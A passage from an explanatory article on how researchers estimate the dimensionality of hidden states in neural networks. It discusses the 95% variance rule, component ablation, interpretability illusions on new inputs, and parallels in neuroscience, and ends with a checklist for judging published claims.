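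The theory also predicted how the points for each of the five processes would be arranged, and a linear readout of the hidden states recovered those arrangements. To test whether the processes use separate directions, Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time while holding the other four fixed, and counted the components needed for 95% of the variance. The five counts added up to 14, while the five sets of states together needed 12 components. The two numbers would be equal if the processes used exactly perpendicular directions. Before training, the sum was far larger than the combined count.

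The task also gives a reason to think that the model uses these dimensions. The best possible predictions depend on ten independent numbers, so a model that predicts nearly perfectly needs at least ten degrees of freedom, and the count shows that little else varies in the hidden states. The researchers didn't test this by intervening on the hidden states, but the task's requirement and the count together leave much less room for unused directions than the count alone would.

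Two further experiments limit how far the result extends. In the first, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the factored code lose some information. At every noise level, the models first settled at about ten dimensions. With more noise, they later expanded to improve their predictions, so a count taken early in training would have been too low for the final representation. In the second, they trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time. A simple recurrent network with 32 coordinates needed about 10 components, and one with 64 needed about 16, although a linear readout could recover all five processes from either network. The count therefore depends partly on the network's width and design.

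For ordinary text, nobody knows how many hidden processes there are, so there is no such prediction to compare a count with.

### Small components that matter

The 95% rule can discard a component that reflects a known mechanism. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with two layers and 16 attention heads, the parts that bring in information from earlier positions. For each of 260,000 tokens in context, they estimated 16 numbers, one per head, rather than measuring hidden states. Each number indicates whether the head tends to favour or oppose that token as the continuation of the text.

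The first principal component of these vectors held 95.19% of the variance, so the 95% rule gives a dimension of 1. This component measures how far the heads as a whole favour or oppose a token. The second component, which held 2.62%, separated tokens that continue a repeated sequence, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat", from other tokens. The heads that earlier work had identified as handling such repetitions strongly influence this component's direction. While the mechanism for handling repetitions was forming, between training steps 9,000 and 17,500, the component's share of the variance among repeated-sequence tokens grew from 2.3% to 6.4%. Number tokens stood out only in the fifth component, which held 0.28%.

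The directions that are useful for a particular prediction can also be few in number but spread over many principal components. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, used the hidden states of language models to predict the brain activity of people listening to speech. They had recordings from electrodes inside the brain for a podcast and a film, and brain scans for spoken stories. For each model and layer, they worked in three steps:

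1. Fit a regression that predicts the recordings from all coordinates of the hidden states.
2. Find the $k$ directions in the hidden states that contribute most to these predictions.
3. Project the hidden states onto those directions, fit a new regression, and measure how well it predicts recordings that played no part in the fitting.

They then repeated the last step with the first $k$ principal components. They defined the number of dimensions needed as the smallest $k$ that reached 99% of the best performance, for both easy-to-predict and hard-to-predict recording sites.

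The regression-based directions reached full performance with 1% to 3% of the model's dimensions (an average of 20 for the podcast), while PCA generally needed hundreds. The directions also carried over between people. In two of the three datasets, directions learned from other participants needed about as few dimensions as those learned from data that included the person being tested.

The figure of 20 is weak evidence about the language model itself. The result held across six model conditions, including a GPT-2 with random weights, so training does not explain why so few dimensions were enough. Paris and Finn also point out that coarse brain recordings may contain too little signal for more dimensions to help. The comparison with PCA is more informative because it used the same recordings and models. It shows that the directions of greatest variance were not the most useful for this prediction,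 but it doesn't show which directions the language model's later layers use.

In other models, the large components do hold most of the relevant information. *State of Mind* (2026) examined Spectator, a model of brain activity whose internal state has 2,048 dimensions, by training a linear readout on only the top principal components. Twelve components recovered half of the full score on two tests, and between 96 and 128 recovered 90%. With 32 components, the readout scored 4.0% on one test, compared with 1.5% for 32 random dimensions. This comparison shows that the large components are better than average, but not that they are the best choice. A readout might recover 90% with far fewer than 96 directions if they were fitted to the task, like those of Paris and Finn.

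### Components from familiar inputs

Principal components depend on the sample, and a model may need other directions for inputs that the sample did not include. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by replacing part of a model with a low-dimensional version and comparing the simplified model's predictions with the original's.

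Researchers trained two-layer transformers with 32 coordinates on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict which type of bracket closes a pair that opened at least ten positions earlier. The second layer does this by comparing vectors for the current position with vectors for earlier positions. They ran PCA without centring on these vectors, using 1,000 training sequences, and projected all the vectors onto the first few directions.

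With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. A version with eight dimensions also fell short of the original on sequences nested more than ten deep. The original was right about 75% of the time on these sequences and often succeeded at depths 11 and 12, where the simplified version did poorly.

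Friedman and colleagues found that the strongest directions encode coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. This is often enough for familiar sequences, but new ones require finer distinctions, which lie in weaker directions. They suggest that including new kinds of input when fitting the components would sometimes close the gap. It might not always help, because an important feature can account for little variance even when the sample contains it.

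They found a similar gap in models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these models on Java, then reduced the matching vectors of one attention head at a time from 64 dimensions to 16. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one particular head reduced agreement on these words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. But there was no visible gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so new inputs do not always expose missing directions.

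A simplification can also make a model seem to generalise better than it does. When Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer of the bracket model to attend only to its highest-scoring position, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deep nesting.

All of these models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. Saying that the bracket model's layer uses four dimensions accurately describes the model's behaviour on familiar sequences but poorly predicts its behaviour on new ones.

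### Structure of the data and structure of the computation

Some interpretability researchers argue that activations alone are not enough to identify which variables a model uses. Activations are transformed inputs, so they preserve patterns in the data that the model never learned to use. They also contain by-products of the model's calculations.

Suppose a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and computes some function of both, treating them as unrelated. If the pairs $(x, y)$ in the data always lie on one complicated curve, an accurate estimator applied to the network's activations would give an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though the network computes with two variables. The low dimension comes from the data, and we could discover this by giving the network a pair that is not on the curve, since it would still compute the function in its usual way.

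The squaring network is an example of the opposite problem. It needs its ten units to build the curve $x^2$, but they also create variation that doesn't affect the output. A real layer may perform thousands of such calculations at once, with overlapping sets of units, and the activations alone don't show which directions later layers use.

The argument also applies to how we divide a space into variables. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, with one direction for colour and another for shape. PCA finds two dimensions. A sparse autoencoder may instead learn four features, one for each combination, because only one is active at a time. The four points are the same whether the model has two variables or four. The number of variables depends on whether later layers read colour and shape separately.

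Critics of the argument have replied in several ways:

- **We can test a candidate direction by changing it and watching the output.** This rules out directions with no effect, but it cannot identify the exact one that the model reads. For example, moving a state along a direction 30 degrees away from the right one still has 87% of the effect.
- **A different breakdown can still be useful.** Knowing that a layer represents red squares is informative even if the model treats red and square separately. Defenders of the argument answer that the raw coordinates also contain everything the model knows, so usefulness has to come from finding the right breakdown.
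- **Methods that look at several layers can help.** They bring in information about the computation, but unused structure can survive from layer to layer. If a layer only rotates its inputs, a curve in the data is still a curve afterwards.

A more direct remedy is to examine gradients, which show how much the output would change if each unit changed slightly. In the squaring network, the gradient for every input is the output weights, 0.2 and 0.4, and the output depends only on the activations' position along that one direction. In deeper networks the gradient varies with the input, and we can run PCA on a collection of gradients as well as on the activations.

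The argument shows that a dimension estimate from activations cannot by itself settle how many variables a model uses, but not that such estimates are usually misleading. Its proponents accept that it does not prove that activation-based methods must fail, and in Shai and colleagues' experiment, analyzing the activations gave the right answer.

### Removing components and measuring the effect

We can test whether a model needs a component by removing it and measuring how much worse the predictions become. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) did this for AlexNet, an early image classifier, in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 principal components explained 80% of the variance, as much as the 2,782 individual units with the highest variance.

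Dey and colleagues then removed components one after another, once in descending order of variance and once in ascending order, and measured AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet photographs. In most layers, removing the largest components reduced accuracy more than removing the units with the highest variance. The large components therefore matter, but this comparison alone does not show that the small ones are dispensable.

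Removing components in ascending order is the better test of the claim that ten are enough, because it shows what happens when only the largest remain. The test has four parts:

1. Choose one layer and replace every component except the first ten with its average value.
2. Run the remaining layers and record the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.
3. Compare this with the loss of the intact model and with the loss when all components are at their averages.
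4. Repeat with ten random directions, and with the first ten components removed instead of kept.

The result needs careful reporting because the error can be large even when the percentage recovered is high. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 7.0 with every component replaced by its average, and 2.5 with all but ten replaced. Keeping those ten components recovers 90% of the difference between 7.0 and 2.0. But a loss of 2.0 corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.5 to choosing among about 12, so the simplified model is much worse at predicting text.

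Removing a component can also cause damage by creating states that the model never encounters. If we remove one of a circle's two components, all its points move onto a diameter, mostly where there were no points before. The later layers may then behave badly even if they do not normally use that component. Replacing a component with its value from another input is less disruptive because each value is realistic, though the combination may not be.

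Comparing a trained network with the same network before training can show whether its dimension came from training. In Shai and colleagues' model, the component count fell from about 100 to 11 during training, so training produced the low dimension. In VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues found that the component counts changed across the layers in a similar way with trained and random weights, so that pattern is little evidence of learning.

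Low dimension in a representation can also come from the input data. If the inputs vary in only ten directions, the output of a linear layer can vary in at most ten, whatever its weights. A paper should therefore also report the count for the inputs, computed with the same threshold and number of points.

A dimension estimate can help us compare models even if the models do not compute with that number of variables. In image classifiers, for example, the estimate for the last hidden layer tracked the test error.

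### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued about the dimension of brain activity for two decades. From the early 2000s, they found that a few components explained most of the activity of dozens to hundreds of neurons, in areas from the smell system of locusts to the motor cortex of primates. In later recordings of many more neurons in mice, explaining the activity took nearly as many components as there were neurons. Perich (2026) argues in *Dimensionality* that these findings need not conflict, because "dimensionality" has several meanings.

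The meanings correspond to ambient, linear and intrinsic dimension, where the ambient dimension is the number of recorded neurons. Perich's example is a sheet of paper folded into an origami crane. We need the three-dimensional shape to describe the wings, but we have to unfold the sheet to read the text printed on it.

In a real example, researchers recorded more than 100 grid cells, which track a rat's position as it moves. PCA showed that the cells' activity lay mostly in about six dimensions. A nonlinear method then showed that the activity formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, whose intrinsic dimension is 2. Perich regards all of these descriptions as valid. The two coordinates on the surface are enough to decode the animal's position accurately, while the shape of the torus matters for understanding how other brain regions might read the signal.

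This resolves disagreements that come only from different definitions, but finding out whether other regions use the two coordinates would take an experiment that changes the activity and measures the effect.

The choice of inputs also matters in neuroscience. Perich notes that simple laboratory tasks limit how much neural activity can vary. Activity in the motor cortex had more dimensions when animals performed many kinds of movement than when they only reached for targets. Friedman and colleagues give an example from vision. Early studies of the retina used images of bars and grids, which could not reveal cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Natural scenes later revealed these cells.

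Perich warns that treating one kind of dimension as a complete measure of neural computation could distract researchers from the processes they want to understand. This risk also applies to language models, where researchers have used the component count, TwoNN and the participation ratio to describe the same hidden states.

### Judging a published claim

To judge a claim such as "95% of the variance lies in ten components, so the model works with ten variables", we can check the following:

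1. **Which points did the researchers measure?** If the hidden states include an extremely long vector at the first token, the count may rise from a few components to thousands without it.
2. **Could sampling or smoothness produce the number?** The sample should have many more than ten independent points, and the count should differ clearly from that of shuffled data or, for a sequence of states, a matched random walk.
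3. **Is there a break after the tenth eigenvalue?** If the eigenvalues fall smoothly, the 95% threshold chose the number, and a 99% threshold might give hundreds.
4. **Did a theory predict ten?** If so, we need to know what the competing theories predicted at the same threshold. A count of ten is weak evidence if every theory would allow it.
5. **Do an untrained network and the input data give a different count?** If they also give ten, the number is not evidence of what the model learned.
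6. **Does the model still work with only the ten components?** The paper should report the increase in loss itself, not only the share recovered, and compare the result with ten random directions.
7. **Does this hold for new inputs?** If the components came from encyclopaedia articles, the test should include code, dialogue and other languages.
8. **Are the ten directions ten variables?** One variable can follow a curve through many directions, as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku does through six. To show that there are ten variables, researchers would have to change each one separately and find the expected change in the output.

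A paper that reports only the count supports the claim that ten directions hold 95% of the variance of these vectors on these inputs. If the paper also shows that the model works with only those ten components, on both familiar and new inputs, it supports the stronger claim that the model needs at most about ten directions in this layer. Only the last check can support the claim about ten variables.

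Shai and colleagues' result agrees with the theory's prediction, and the comparison with untrained networks supports it. Their linear readouts also recover the expected geometry. They did not remove components or change the variables one at a time. Even in their experiment, the number of variables depends on the description, because the ten dimensions can be counted as ten variables or as five processes with two numbers each.
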